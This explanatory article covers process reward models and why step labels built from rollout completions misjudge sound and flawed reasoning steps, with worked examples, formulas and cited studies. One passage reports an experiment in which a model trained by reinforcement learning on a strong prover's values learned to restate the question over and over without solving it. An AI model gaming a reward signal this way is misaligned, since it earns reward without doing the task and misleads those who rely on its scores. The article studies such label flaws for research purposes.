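# Why rollout-based step labels misjudge flawed and sound reasoning steps

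## How do a model's completions become a label for a reasoning step?

A large language model usually writes out its working before it answers a mathematical problem. A process reward model (PRM) is a second model that scores each step of this working, where a step is a segment of the solution, usually a line or a paragraph. Developers need many labeled steps to train a PRM, and since late 2023 they have often generated the labels automatically. A language model continues the solution several times from each step, and the step passes if the continuations reach the known answer. These labels are inexpensive to produce, but some flawed steps pass and some sound ones fail.

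That matters because other systems act on a PRM's scores. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts the uses into two groups. While a model is answering a question, a PRM can rank finished solutions or guide a search among unfinished ones. During reinforcement learning, it can supply a reward at every step, whereas an outcome reward model scores only the whole solution and supplies one reward at the end. Ranking needs a single number per solution. Developers commonly take the lowest step score or multiply all the step scores, so one misjudged step can give a good solution a low score.

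### Human labels and what they cost

Early step labels came from people. For *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), annotators read model-written solutions to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and marked the first step with a "major mistake", meaning a step that contained incorrect information or that made the correct solution unreachable unless someone undid it. Every step before the mistake counted as correct, and the mistake and everything after it counted as incorrect. The second criterion concerns whether a solution can still be rescued, which is close to what the automatic methods later measured.

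In 2023 OpenAI released PRM800K, a set of 800,000 human labels for steps in model-written solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset. Annotators rated each step good, neutral or bad. OpenAI found that supervising the steps worked much better than supervising only the outcomes, and its step-supervised model solved 78% of a representative sample of MATH test problems. Researchers still compare automatic labels against PRM800K.

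Few groups could afford to repeat the exercise. For a sense of the prices, *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark of logical and scientific reasoning, paid its annotators 2 US dollars per question, and a question took them about ten minutes. The first large automatic dataset covered roughly 440,000 solutions. At the same rate, and with one annotator per solution, labelling it by hand would have cost about $880,000 and 73,000 hours of work. (This is only an order of magnitude, since the problems differ.)

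Finding errors by hand is difficult as well as expensive. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) hired people with doctoral-level mathematics to find errors in solutions to hard problems. The annotators hesitated whenever they were unsure of the right approach, so the team gave them the reference solutions. The team still threw out about 30% of the material, mostly because too few annotators agreed.

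### The Math-Shepherd procedure

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *MATH-SHEPHERD*, replaced the annotator with a language model and an answer check. They took the idea from Monte Carlo tree search, in which a game-playing program can judge a position by playing on from it many times and counting the wins. Their method needs problems with a known final answer, called the reference answer.

1. Split the solution into steps. The usual rule cuts at line breaks.
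2. Take the prefix, meaning the problem together with every step up to and including the one under judgement.
3. Hand the prefix to a model, the *completer*, which writes N separate continuations, each running to a final answer. One such continuation is a *completion*. Many papers borrow the word "rollout" from reinforcement learning for the same thing.
4. Compare the final answer of each completion with the reference answer.
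5. Turn the tally of matches into a label for the step.

The label depends only on whether the completions' final answers match the reference answer. Nothing in this list checks the step itself or the reasoning in the completions. The survey by Zheng, Zhu and colleagues mistakenly describes Math-Shepherd as validating steps with symbolic tools.

There are two ways to do the last item on the list. Write $a_1, \dots, a_N$ for the final answers of the N completions from step $i$, and $a^*$ for the reference answer. The hard label is a yes or a no:

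$$y_i^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_j = a^* \text{ for at least one } j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The soft label is the share of completions that succeed, where $\mathbb{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false:

$$y_i^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(a_j = a^*)$$

In an invented example, a problem asks how many positive integers below 100 are multiples of 3 or 5, and the reference answer is 46. A model has written a four-step solution, and the completer tries eight times to finish the solution from each step.

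| Step | Text | Completions that reach 46 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | There are 33 multiples of 3 below 100. | 5 of 8 | 0.625 | correct |
| 2 | There are 19 multiples of 5 below 100. | 3 of 8 | 0.375 | correct |
| 3 | So 33 + 19 = 52 of the numbers qualify. | 0 of 8 | 0 | wrong |
| 4 | The answer is 52. | not tried | none | none |

For example, the eight completions from step 2 end in 46, 52, 52, 46, 47, 52, 46 and 52. Three of them match the correct answer, 46, so the soft label is 3/8 = 0.375. The hard label is "correct" because at least one completion matches. Step 3 counts the six multiples of 15 twice because they are in both lists. None of the completions from step 3 reaches 46, so the step gets a zero.

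Both kinds of label are correct here, but the soft label for step 2 is much lower than the one for step 1, even though both steps are plainly true. Some of this difference could be chance. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, point out that the share of successes is an estimate from a small sample, and that a second run from the same prefix could give a different count. If the completer's real chance of success from step 2 were exactly 0.375, the share over eight completions would have a standard deviation of about 0.17.

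The threshold for a hard label is very lenient, since a step is labelled correct even if seven of its eight completions fail. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) defend this threshold for logical reasoning, "regardless of false positives", in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*. Their reasoning seems to be that a single success shows the right answer is still reachable, so the prefix can't contain a fatal error. How strong this argument is depends on how the successful completion reached the answer.

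In Math-Shepherd, the completer was LLemma-7B, a language model for mathematics, and N was 8. Wang and colleagues sampled 15 solutions per training problem from each of two small models. After removing duplicates, they had about 170,000 solutions for GSM8K and 270,000 for MATH. They trained their reward models on the hard labels, mostly for convenience, because an ordinary language model can learn to output one of two markers, for "has potential" and "no potential", without any change to its architecture.

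Other groups used the same basic method but changed the details. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba started from about 500,000 problems with six to eight solutions each. They split the solutions into steps at blank lines, ran eight completions per step and tried both kinds of label. Luo and colleagues at Google DeepMind noticed that many of Math-Shepherd's steps, which were single lines, were not coherent units of meaning. They instead let any run of consecutive text count as a step, aiming for about sixteen steps per solution.

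The method is still widely used in 2026, and it has spread beyond mathematics. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) applies it to reasoning about software tests, with a stricter threshold. A step's success rate must stay high enough relative to the previous step's rate, and a first step must reach at least 0.5. A first step with three successes in eight completions would fail under this rule, though the same completions would pass it in Math-Shepherd.

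### Stopping at the first wrong step

Step 4 in the example has no label because most users of the method stop at the first step with a hard label of "wrong". Wang and colleagues describe labels for every step and state no such rule, but Zhang and colleagues delete everything after that first "wrong" step from their training data to avoid confusing the model.

ProcessBench asks only for the earliest error in a solution because correctness becomes ambiguous after an error. It gives the example of a step that computes x = 2 where x should be 3, followed by a step that does flawless algebra with the 2. The second step follows from what precedes it, but it does not lead toward the correct answer. Under this convention, all the labels of a solution reduce to one number, the position of the first error, or to "none" if every step passes.

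Stopping early also saves computation. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) note in *SCAN* that a ten-step solution needs 80 completions at eight per step. Luo and colleagues avoid most of these with a binary search. They test the middle of the solution first. If any completion from there succeeds, they look for the error in the second half, and if none does, they look in the first half. They repeat this until the remaining piece is short enough to count as a single step. A ten-step solution then needs about four tests, or 32 completions. Together with a scheme for reusing old completions, the search produced 15 million labels on a budget that yielded 200,000 by the original method. But the search relies on every test being correct, and one wrong result at the midpoint sends it into the wrong half.

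### Two kinds of error

Wang and colleagues define the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer", and acknowledge that this definition introduces some noise. Outcome labels are noisy too, since a solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning is still labelled correct. Wang and colleagues found the noise in their step labels tolerable because most labels matched their own judgement on a small sample of steps and the resulting PRM worked well. But they wrote that the effect of the noise on reward models was still undetermined.

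A label is noisy here if it doesn't match the step's validity. A step is valid if it is true and follows from what comes before it. Unlike the step's potential, its validity doesn't depend on which completer continues the solution. Steps fall into four cases, depending on whether they are valid and whether their hard label is positive.

| | Label: correct | Label: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Step is sound** | true positive | false negative |
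| **Step is flawed** | false positive | true negative |

"Positive" here means that the procedure labels a step correct. A false positive is therefore a flawed step labeled correct, and a false negative is a sound step labeled wrong. In the example above, steps 1 and 2 are true positives and step 3 is a true negative. If one completion from step 3 had happened to correct the double counting and reach 46, step 3 would have been a false positive.

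Some papers count the detection of an error as the positive result, which swaps the meanings of "false positive" and "false negative". *BioPRM* (2026), which verifies laboratory protocols in biology, treats "error" as the positive class in all its detection metrics, so a flawed step that goes undetected is a false *negative*. Ding and colleagues avoid the problem by describing where the labels place the first error. Under-estimation means the labels place it too early, so a sound step is labelled "wrong". Over-estimation means they place it too late or miss it altogether, so a flawed step is labelled "correct".

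### ProcessBench and best-of-N

Counting such errors requires knowing which steps are actually flawed. The most common reference is ProcessBench, from Alibaba's Qwen team. It contains 3,400 solutions by twelve models to problems from GSM8K, MATH, and the harder, olympiad-level OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. A model under test must identify the earliest flawed step in each solution or report that there is none. Three experts first reviewed each solution. If they disagreed, the team added a fourth and then a fifth, and kept the solution only if three of them gave the same answer.

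The experts who labeled ProcessBench count wrong calculations, invalid deductions and misused concepts as flaws. They count a missing justification only if it affects the validity of the solution. *LeanPRM* (2026), a verifier whose training labels come from the proof-checking language Lean, instead marks the first step that lacks a justification. A true but unsupported claim can therefore be an error in LeanPRM's labels but acceptable in ProcessBench.

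A model's score on ProcessBench combines two accuracies. One is the share of flawed solutions in which it names exactly the right step, $A_{\text{flawed}}$, and the other is the share of fully correct solutions that it clears, $A_{\text{correct}}$. The score is their harmonic mean, which the benchmark calls F1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \, A_{\text{flawed}} \, A_{\text{correct}}}{A_{\text{flawed}} + A_{\text{correct}}}$$

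F1 here is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones, so it stays close to the lower of the two. A model that never reports an error would get 0% and 100%, for an ordinary average of 50 and an F1 of 0. Accuracies of 50% and 90% give an F1 of about 64. A model gets no credit for naming a step next to the real error.

The older test of a reward model is best-of-N. A model writes N candidate solutions to a problem (8 for Zhang and colleagues, 256 for Wang and colleagues), and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The test grades only the final answer of that solution, so one that reaches the right answer through a flawed step gets the same grade as a sound one.

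## What do the labels measure, if not the validity of the step?

The labels measure the completer's chance of reaching the right answer from a given point in the solution. Researchers in reinforcement learning call this quantity the *value* of that point. Write $\pi$ for the completer and $c_i$ for the prefix that ends with step $i$. If $a$ is the final answer of one completion, the value of the prefix is

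$$V^{\pi}(c_i) = \Pr_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid c_i)}\left(a = a^*\right)$$

Each completion is then like a toss of a biased coin that lands heads with probability $V^{\pi}(c_i)$. The soft label is the share of heads in N tosses, so on average it equals the value.

The hard label depends on the value too. It comes out "correct" unless all N completions fail:

$$\Pr\left(y_i^{\text{hard}} = 1\right) = 1 - \left(1 - V^{\pi}(c_i)\right)^N$$

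With eight completions, a prefix with a value of 0.1 passes 57% of the time, and one with a value of 0.375 passes 98% of the time. The formula behind these figures, 1 − (1 − value)^N, also gives the success rate of a model that makes N attempts and has a perfect checker pick the best one, as Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) note in *Rewarding Progress*. So a hard label works like a single attempt by a much stronger completer.

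Two completers can give the same step different labels, even though the step's validity doesn't depend on the completer $\pi$.

Setlur and colleagues illustrate this with one correct and one incorrect step towards the same solution. A weak model rarely reaches the answer from either step, and a strong model reaches it from both. A third model, with a more useful mix of strengths and weaknesses, succeeds only from the correct step, so only its labels would match the validity of the steps.

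Value, unlike validity, can also recover after an error. A prefix that contains an error still contains it however many good steps follow, so *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) treats every extension of a flawed prefix as flawed. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) trained a reward model whose score at every word approximates the expected final score. On a list of the first ten Fibonacci numbers with a 10 in place of the 8, the score dropped sharply at the 10 and partly recovered as the later numbers came out right. Nikulkov notes that such an expectation depends on which model writes the rest, and that it captures the expected outcome, "not intrinsic prefix quality".

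### When would value and validity agree?

They agree if the completer always succeeds from a sound prefix and never succeeds from a flawed one:

$$V^{\pi}(c_i) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c_i \text{ contains no error} \\ 0 & \text{if } c_i \text{ contains an error} \end{cases}$$

Under this condition, a single completion would show whether a prefix is sound, and the hard and soft labels would be identical. With real completers, however, some sound prefixes have values below 1, which makes false negatives possible, and some flawed prefixes have values above 0, which makes false positives possible.

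In *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024) wanted to know which steps were mistakes, but human labels were too expensive. They instead tried to approximate $V^*$, the value function of an optimal policy, meaning an ideal solver that can finish the problem from any logically valid intermediate state. $V^*$ equals 1 for a prefix with no mistakes and 0 for a prefix with a mistake "which will result in an incorrect final answer". They used their best trained model in place of the ideal solver, sampled many completions from each prefix, and typically marked the step good if at least half of them succeeded.

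Even with the ideal solver, $V^*$ reflects at best the validity of the whole prefix, not of a single step. Suppose that step 3 contains a mistake and step 4 is valid. The prefix that ends with step 4 still has $V^* = 0$ because it includes the mistake, but a model that judges steps should give step 4 a 1. Because of this difference, Havrilla and colleagues called models trained on these labels stepwise outcome reward models rather than PRMs. The convention of discarding everything after the first error hides the difference, since up to that point a step is sound exactly when its prefix is.

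The labels were of limited use in these experiments. Models trained to write each step after a "good" or "bad" marker did worse than models trained simply on correct solutions. The models trained with markers often followed a "bad" marker with valid steps and a correct final answer, so they had apparently not learned what the markers meant. The labels or the training method could be at fault, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

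A good mathematician who is given a page of working with a slip on the third line will notice it, correct it and finish the problem. With her as the completer, the value of that flawed page is close to 1. An ideal solver, one that meets the condition, would therefore have to continue sound work perfectly but be unable to recover from mistakes in unsound work. Better mathematical ability doesn't obviously bring a model closer to this combination. The definition of $V^*$ avoids the issue by counting only mistakes that will lead to a wrong answer, but whether a mistake does so depends on who continues the work.

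A weaker condition would be enough for many purposes. If every sound prefix had a higher value than every flawed one, some cut-off between them would sort the steps correctly without any exact zeros and ones. Li and Li (2024), in *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings*, prove a result of this kind. They assume an ideal policy with two properties:

- After a correct prefix, it is much more likely to write a correct next step than a wrong one.
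- It is more likely to reach the right answer from a correct prefix than from a wrong one.

The proof rests on the fact that the value before a step is an average over the steps that might come next. Let $p$ be the chance that the next step is correct. Then

$$V_{\text{before}} = p \, V_{\text{after correct step}} + (1 - p) \, V_{\text{after wrong step}}$$

If a correct step leads to a higher value than a wrong one, the value before the step lies between the two, because it is an average over the possible next steps. A correct step therefore raises the value and a wrong one lowers it, and Li and Li conclude that this holds for each further step. The unaided success rate, which is the value before any steps, lies between the values after correct steps and those after wrong steps, and is far above the latter.

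The equation also shows that equally valid steps can raise the value by very different amounts, depending on how hard they are for the completer. If the completer would almost certainly have got the step right anyway, $p$ is close to 1 and the value hardly changes. Getting a hard step right removes a large risk of failure, so the value rises sharply.

But the ranking depends mostly on the second assumption, which treats all correct prefixes as alike. A correct prefix that begins a bad approach may have a lower value than a wrong prefix with an obvious typo. Li and Li trained a PRM to reproduce their ranking, and it raised best-of-N accuracy on 500 MATH problems from 39.8% to 51.4% for solutions by Llama-3-70B-Instruct. That is a big improvement, but best-of-N grades final answers, so it is weak evidence of whether the ranking tracks validity.

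### Four steps towards one answer

An invented problem shows how a step's label can disagree with its validity. The task is to find the remainder when $7^{100}$ is divided by 13, which is 9. The quick method uses the fact that $7^{12}$ leaves a remainder of 1. Since $100 = 8 \times 12 + 4$, the answer is the remainder of $7^4 = 2401$. The values below are guesses for a small language model that works without tools.

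| Case | Written so far | Step to label | Valid? | Likely value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid step towards a dead end | nothing | $7^{100}$ has 85 digits, and long division by 13 will give the remainder. | yes | 0.1 |
| Valid step that leaves hard work | nothing | 49 leaves a remainder of 10, so $7^{100}$ leaves the same remainder as $10^{50}$. | yes | 0.5 |
| False remark that nothing later uses | $7^{100}$ leaves the same remainder as $7^4$. | 13 is the fifth prime number. | no | 0.9 |
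| Valid step after an error | $100 = 8 \times 12 + 6$, so $7^{100}$ leaves the same remainder as $7^6$. | $7^6$ leaves a remainder of 12. | yes | 0.05 |

The long division would work if someone carried it out correctly. A small model that tries to write out 85 digits will usually get one of them wrong, and the value reaches 0.1 only because some completions will abandon the plan. If the same model had a Python interpreter, the value of the same step would rise to nearly 1.

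In the second case the approach is fine, but the model still has to deal with a fiftieth power, so the soft label would be around 0.5 even though the step is flawless. The hard label would almost certainly be "correct", since the chance that all eight completions fail is about 0.4%.

The remark about primes is wrong because 13 is the sixth prime. The error doesn't affect the calculation, so the value stays about the same and either kind of label would pass the step. ProcessBench's annotators look for false statements like this one, but counting correct answers would almost never reveal it.

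The last step is true, because $7^6$ is 117,649, which leaves a remainder of 12. But the solution should have been working with $7^4$ by then. A completer that continues from this step will answer 12. It can reach the correct answer, 9, only if it goes back and fixes the division of 100 by 12.

### Is a reward model supposed to predict or to judge?

Completions estimate the chance that a solution will eventually succeed, which Zhang and colleagues think a value model should predict. A PRM, in their view, should judge deterministically whether the current step is correct. They suspect that training a PRM on these estimates limits how well it performs and generalises, and they blame the mismatch between the labels and the PRM's purpose for much of the trouble their own PRMs had in finding errors.

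Jia and colleagues agree about the target. They object that a step's score under the completion method depends on what comes after it, which makes the error hard to locate. They instead treat a solution as flawed if its final answer is wrong, and train a model to identify which prefix is responsible. This removes the completer, but the outcome labels are still noisy, because a solution that reaches the right answer by luck counts as sound throughout.

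Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, acknowledge in a footnote that some researchers define a PRM as a kind of value function, but they choose step correctness. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes PRMs as predicting step correctness, but also mentions that completions can supply their training data. The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) has a separate criterion, "utility", for whether a step contributes to reaching the right answer, and lists the value function as one way to measure it.

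Whether a label is wrong depends on what it is defined to measure. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) treats any mismatch with the step's correctness as label noise. Its example of a false positive is an incorrect step that gets a high reward because the model later corrects itself. But if the label is meant to measure value, a high reward is right for that step, because the model was likely to succeed from there. The label could then be wrong only by misestimating that likelihood.

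### Why some researchers want value

Wang and colleagues deliberately define a good step by its value, because they take the purpose of reasoning to be reaching a well-founded outcome. On this view, a true statement that doesn't help reach the answer has little value.

Li and colleagues likewise define the quality of a step as the probability of success from its prefix, "instead of assigning an isolated correctness label". They point out that a PRM guiding a search has only the problem and the steps so far as input, and must estimate how promising those steps are. Their concern is the sampling noise from using few completions. Their model, BetaPRM, predicts a distribution over the possible values of a prefix, with one number for the best estimate and another for the confidence in it. They trained it on the counts from 16 completions per prefix. It was better than a standard PRM at picking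 the best of 16 solutions, by 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points on average depending on the underlying model, but about the same at detecting wrong steps. One would expect this if predicting success and detecting errors are partly separate skills.

The case for value is clearest in search. Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, distinguished reward, which evaluates the steps already written, from value, which predicts whether those steps will lead to a correct answer. They made this distinction more than a year before Zhang and colleagues and, unlike them, favored value, at least for a model that has to choose its next step.

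One of their tests was the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. If the numbers are 4, 4, 10 and 10, the move 10 − 10 = 0 is correct arithmetic, but it leaves 0, 4 and 4, which can't make 24. The move 10 × 10 = 100 leaves 100, 4 and 4, and (100 − 4) / 4 = 24. Both moves are valid, so a perfect judge of validity would score them equally, while a model of value would score the second higher.

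Yu and colleagues estimated the value without sampling completions from each step. They sampled whole solutions and labelled every step in a solution 1 if the final answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. A model that minimises squared error on these labels predicts, for each prefix, the average label of the solutions that begin with it. That average is the share of those solutions that succeeded, which is an estimate of the value. With this model guiding the search, a 7-billion-parameter language model solved 78.7% of the Game of 24 puzzles, compared with 11% when it simply wrote out its most likely answer.

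### Rewarding the change in value

Setlur and colleagues go further in rejecting validity as the target. They argue that a model may need to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps on its way to discovering an answer, so rewarding only correct steps may not improve it the most. They also don't think value is the right reward, because it mixes up the quality of a step with the quality of the position before it.

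Their example comes from beam search, in which a program extends several partial solutions at once and keeps only the most promising. One candidate step lowers the chance of success by 0.05, but starts from a good position. Another raises it by 0.20 from a worse position. A search that ranks by value keeps the harmful step and throws away the helpful one, since the first still has the higher total. Setlur and colleagues propose to reward *progress* instead, meaning the change in value that a step brings about:

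$$A^{\mu}(\text{step } i) = V^{\mu}(c_i) - V^{\mu}(c_{i-1})$$

In reinforcement learning this difference is the *advantage* of the step. The letter $\mu$ stands for the completer, which they call the prover. They insist that the prover should differ from the model being improved, because otherwise the extra reward leads to exactly the same update as rewarding the final answer alone. The prover's values never change if it is so weak that it fails from every step, or so strong that it succeeds from every step.

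One of their experiments shows the danger of using plain value. When they trained a model by reinforcement learning on the values of a strong prover, it learned to rephrase the question over and over and never solved it. A strong prover can still finish the problem after a pointless restatement, so the restatement gets a high value even though it makes no progress.

They tested the idea on MATH with Google's 2-, 9- and 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models. Each model searched for solutions using a mixture of its own estimated value and the prover's estimated progress. This was over 8% more accurate than picking among complete solutions with an outcome reward model. In reinforcement learning, the mixture beat outcome rewards by more than 7% on the two smaller models, and reached the same accuracy with about a sixth of the training samples. The best prover was sometimes weaker than the model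 it helped. For example, the 27-billion-parameter model did better with the 9-billion-parameter model as its prover than with itself.

These results are good evidence that progress is a useful reward for getting more right answers, but not that it identifies valid steps, which Setlur and colleagues don't claim. In the problem about $7^{100}$, the false remark about primes would get a change of about 0, and so would the valid step that follows an error, because the value was already low. For the valid step, this is a better label than a plain value of 0.05, since it doesn't penalize the step for an earlier mistake. But it doesn't distinguish the valid step from the false remark.

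The change in value is also noisier than the value itself, because it combines the errors of two estimates. In the earlier example with multiples of 3 and 5, the second step would get a reward of −0.25, with a standard deviation of about 0.24. Setlur and colleagues reduce this noise by training a model on many prefixes, which averages some of it out. They found it was better to cover more solutions when the budget was small, and to run more completions from each prefix when it was larger.

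### Which target suits which use

When a search or reinforcement learning only has to produce correct final answers, value is the sensible thing to estimate, preferably with some credit for progress. A label that disagrees with validity may then be what its users want, because a false remark that does no harm is irrelevant to that aim, while a true step into a dead end makes a correct answer less likely.

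Using the scores to rank finished solutions is harder to justify. A finished solution has no remaining steps whose outcome needs predicting, and as Yu and colleagues point out, its score is just the probability that its answer is correct. Yet ranking by the lowest step score or by the product of the scores makes sense only if the scores measure validity. Suppose a flawless solution to a hard problem has step values of 0.3, 0.6 and 1. Its lowest score is 0.3 and its product is 0.18, so even though it overcame the early difficulty, that difficulty would rank it below an easy-looking kind of solution whose values were never low.

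Validity is the right target whenever someone will rely on the steps themselves. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) lists debugging, education and agents that use tools as cases where one incorrect step can do damage even if the final answer is right. A student who reads that 13 is the fifth prime has learned something false, whether or not the final remainder is correct. An agent that emails the wrong customer halfway through a task can't undo it by finishing the task correctly. Validity is also the right target for ProcessBench, which gives no credit for knowing that a solution would probably have reached the right answer.

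## How does a flawed step come to be labelled correct?

A flawed step gets the hard label "correct" if at least one completion from it reaches the right final answer, whether the completer relied on the step, repaired it or ignored it.

The earlier problem was to count the positive integers below 100 that are multiples of 3 or 5, and the answer is 46. Suppose a model writes as its second step, "There are 20 multiples of 5 below 100." The right number is 19, because 100 itself isn't below 100. The following five invented completions from that step all reach 46.

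| Route | How the completion continues |
|---|---|
| Open correction | Wait, 100 is not below 100, so there are only 19. Six numbers are on both lists, and 33 + 19 − 6 = 46. |
| Silent correction | Six numbers are on both lists, and 33 + 19 − 6 = 46. |
| Cancelling error | Seven numbers are on both lists, and 33 + 20 − 7 = 46. |
| Unused claim | Every 15 consecutive numbers include 7 multiples of 3 or 5, which makes 42 up to 90. Adding 93, 95, 96 and 99 gives 46. |
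| Guess | The lists overlap a bit, so the answer must be somewhat below 53. It is 46. |

The first two completions use the correct count, but only one mentions the change. The third counts seven multiples of 15 instead of six, which cancels out the extra multiple of 5. The fourth counts in a different way and doesn't use the 20. The fifth reaches the right answer by luck. None of them is evidence that there are 20 multiples of 5 below 100.

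### A completer that notices the problem

*Athena* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from Math-Shepherd's, gives an example of open correction. The task is to find the smallest possible sum of two perfect squares whose difference is 133. The prefix calls the squares $x^2$ and $y^2$ and correctly writes $(x+y)(x-y) = 133$. It then wrongly gives the prime factorization of 133 as 13 × 10 and concludes that $x + y = 13$ and $x - y = 10$.

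This is wrong twice over, since 13 × 10 is 130 and 10 isn't prime. The real factorization is 7 × 19.

A weak completer solves the two equations as given and gets $x = 23/2$ and $y = 3/2$. It then makes another mistake by giving the sum of the squares as 529/4, which is only the larger square. The sum for these values is 538/4, or 134.5. The completion fails, so the flawed prefix gets no credit from it.

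A strong completer backtracks because $x$ and $y$ wouldn't be integers, and finds two other factor pairs, 133 × 1 and 19 × 7. The first pair gives 67 and 66, whose squares add up to 8,845. The second gives 13 and 6, whose squares differ by 169 − 36 = 133 and add up to 169 + 36 = 205. The right answer is 205, so this one completion is enough to label the prefix "correct".

The strong completer's output never mentions that 13 × 10 isn't 133, only that $x$ and $y$ come out as fractions. If the prefix had used 13 × 11 instead, $x$ and $y$ would have been the integers 12 and 1, and the same check would have missed the error. So whether a completer repairs an error depends partly on whether the error leads to a visibly absurd result, which has little to do with how serious the error is.

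*An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2025) shows a similar case in which the completer corrects an obvious error in the sixth step. Sun and colleagues also ran completions from 1,000 steps that people had labelled for PRM800K, and some of the steps marked as wrong still led to at least one right answer. They take this as a sign that certain errors do only minor harm, which suggests that a flawed step can also be labelled correct without the completer openly correcting it.

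### Errors that survive

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) examines solutions that reach the right answer despite an error. Three frontier models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each answered 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions. Physicists and language models looked for the first false statement in each solution. Of the 154 solutions with the right answer, 24 contained a false statement.

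The models wrote these solutions in full, without being given a flawed prefix. But if one had been cut off just after its error, the rest would have been a successful completion. The 24 cases therefore give an idea of how the routes look in practice.

In eight of them, the model either abandoned the approach that contained the error or corrected the error before the end. One model claimed that a matrix had rank one, worked out several steps later that the rank was $d$, and used the correct value from then on.

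In another seven cases, the answer didn't depend on the false claim. One question asked for the amplitude of a wave after it had passed through a slab of material. The model described the wave's phase incorrectly, but the question wasn't about the phase.

Seven more errors were numerical or algebraic and did not change the result. One of these is the clearest real example of a cancelling error: a spurious factor, equal to either 1 or −1, appeared in both halves of a calculation. The two copies multiplied to 1, so they did not affect the answer.

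The last two solutions reached the right answer by luck. Part of one question was whether a certain frequency goes up or down when a violinist puts a mute on the bridge. The model answered "down" on the grounds that the *amplitude* goes down. The frequency does go down, but the reason is that the mute adds mass.

Errors can also cancel by luck and leave a correct final answer. *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (Deng, 2026) reproduces a small model's solution to a die-rolling problem whose correct answer is 7/54. The model adds 1/9, 1/18 and 1/18 and gets 7/18, although the sum is 2/9. It then multiplies 7/18 by 1/27 and gets 7/54, although the product is 7/486. A labeller who ran this completion from the first mistake would count it as a success.

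How easily a model can guess depends on the form of the answer. With four options, a completer that picks at random is right a quarter of the time, and at least one of eight completions is right about 90% of the time, so almost any step would pass, whatever it contained. For Athena's training data, Wang and colleagues turned multiple-choice questions into open ones to deter guessing, and removed problems that ask for a judgement or a proof. This helps a lot, but an open question can still contain a small choice, like the "up or down" in the violin question.

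### How often do right answers rest on flawed reasoning?

How often a solution with a correct answer contains flawed reasoning depends greatly on the model and the problems. Zhang and colleagues sampled eight solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter language model for mathematics, and had people check the reasoning in a random selection of those with correct answers. The share with an error rose from 5.1% on grade-school problems to 43.4% on olympiad problems.

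| Source | Model | Problems | Right answers with flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | GSM8K | 5.1% |
| | | MATH | 11.9% |
| | | OlympiadBench | 27.4% |
| | | Omni-MATH | 43.4% |
| Yeadon and colleagues | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro | physics, Humanity's Last Exam | 15.6% (24 of 154) |
| Deng | four models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters | selected AIME problems | 96.7% (231 of 239) |

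The figure for the frontier models is rough. Physicists and language models agreed on whether a solution contained an error for only 79% of the solutions that both had checked, and the lead author had to settle the labels for 16 of the 24 flawed solutions. The checkers also knew the right answers, which may have led them to miss subtle errors in solutions that reached those answers.

Deng's figure isn't a general rate, because most of the problems behind it were at the very edge of what the tested models could do. The problems come from the AIME, an American school competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Four small models tried each problem 4,096 times. The 239 solutions are right answers to problems that some of these models solved at least once and others never did. Two stronger models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, graded the reasoning and agreed on 228 of the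 solutions. A further check by Claude and a manual review settled the other 11.

The two 2026 figures also measure different things. Yeadon and colleagues count any false statement, even one the model later takes back, while Deng's judges count a solution as flawed only if its argument depends on the flaw. By Yeadon and colleagues' own sorting, only two of their 154 right answers (1.3%) would count as flawed under Deng's rule, compared with 96.7% for the small models.

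This large gap makes sense because right answers can come from sound solutions or lucky ones. If a model can almost never solve a problem properly, nearly all its right answers are lucky. On one AIME problem, a model reached the right answer, 735, in six of 4,096 attempts. Random guessing among the thousand possible answers would be right about four times on average in that many attempts.

One of those six solutions reaches the correct answer despite three errors. It assumes that $x$ and $x^3$ always leave the same remainder when divided by 27, which is false for $x = 2$. It then adds up 27 numbers as if they were evenly spaced, which they aren't. It also miscalculates 27 × 545 as 14,735, then keeps the last three digits, as the problem requires, to get 735. The true product is 14,715, so multiplying correctly would have given the wrong answer, 715.

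### Why these are not false-positive rates

The table gives percentages of finished solutions, so a ten-step solution with one flawed step counts once. A false-positive rate, by contrast, is the share of flawed steps that are labelled correct.

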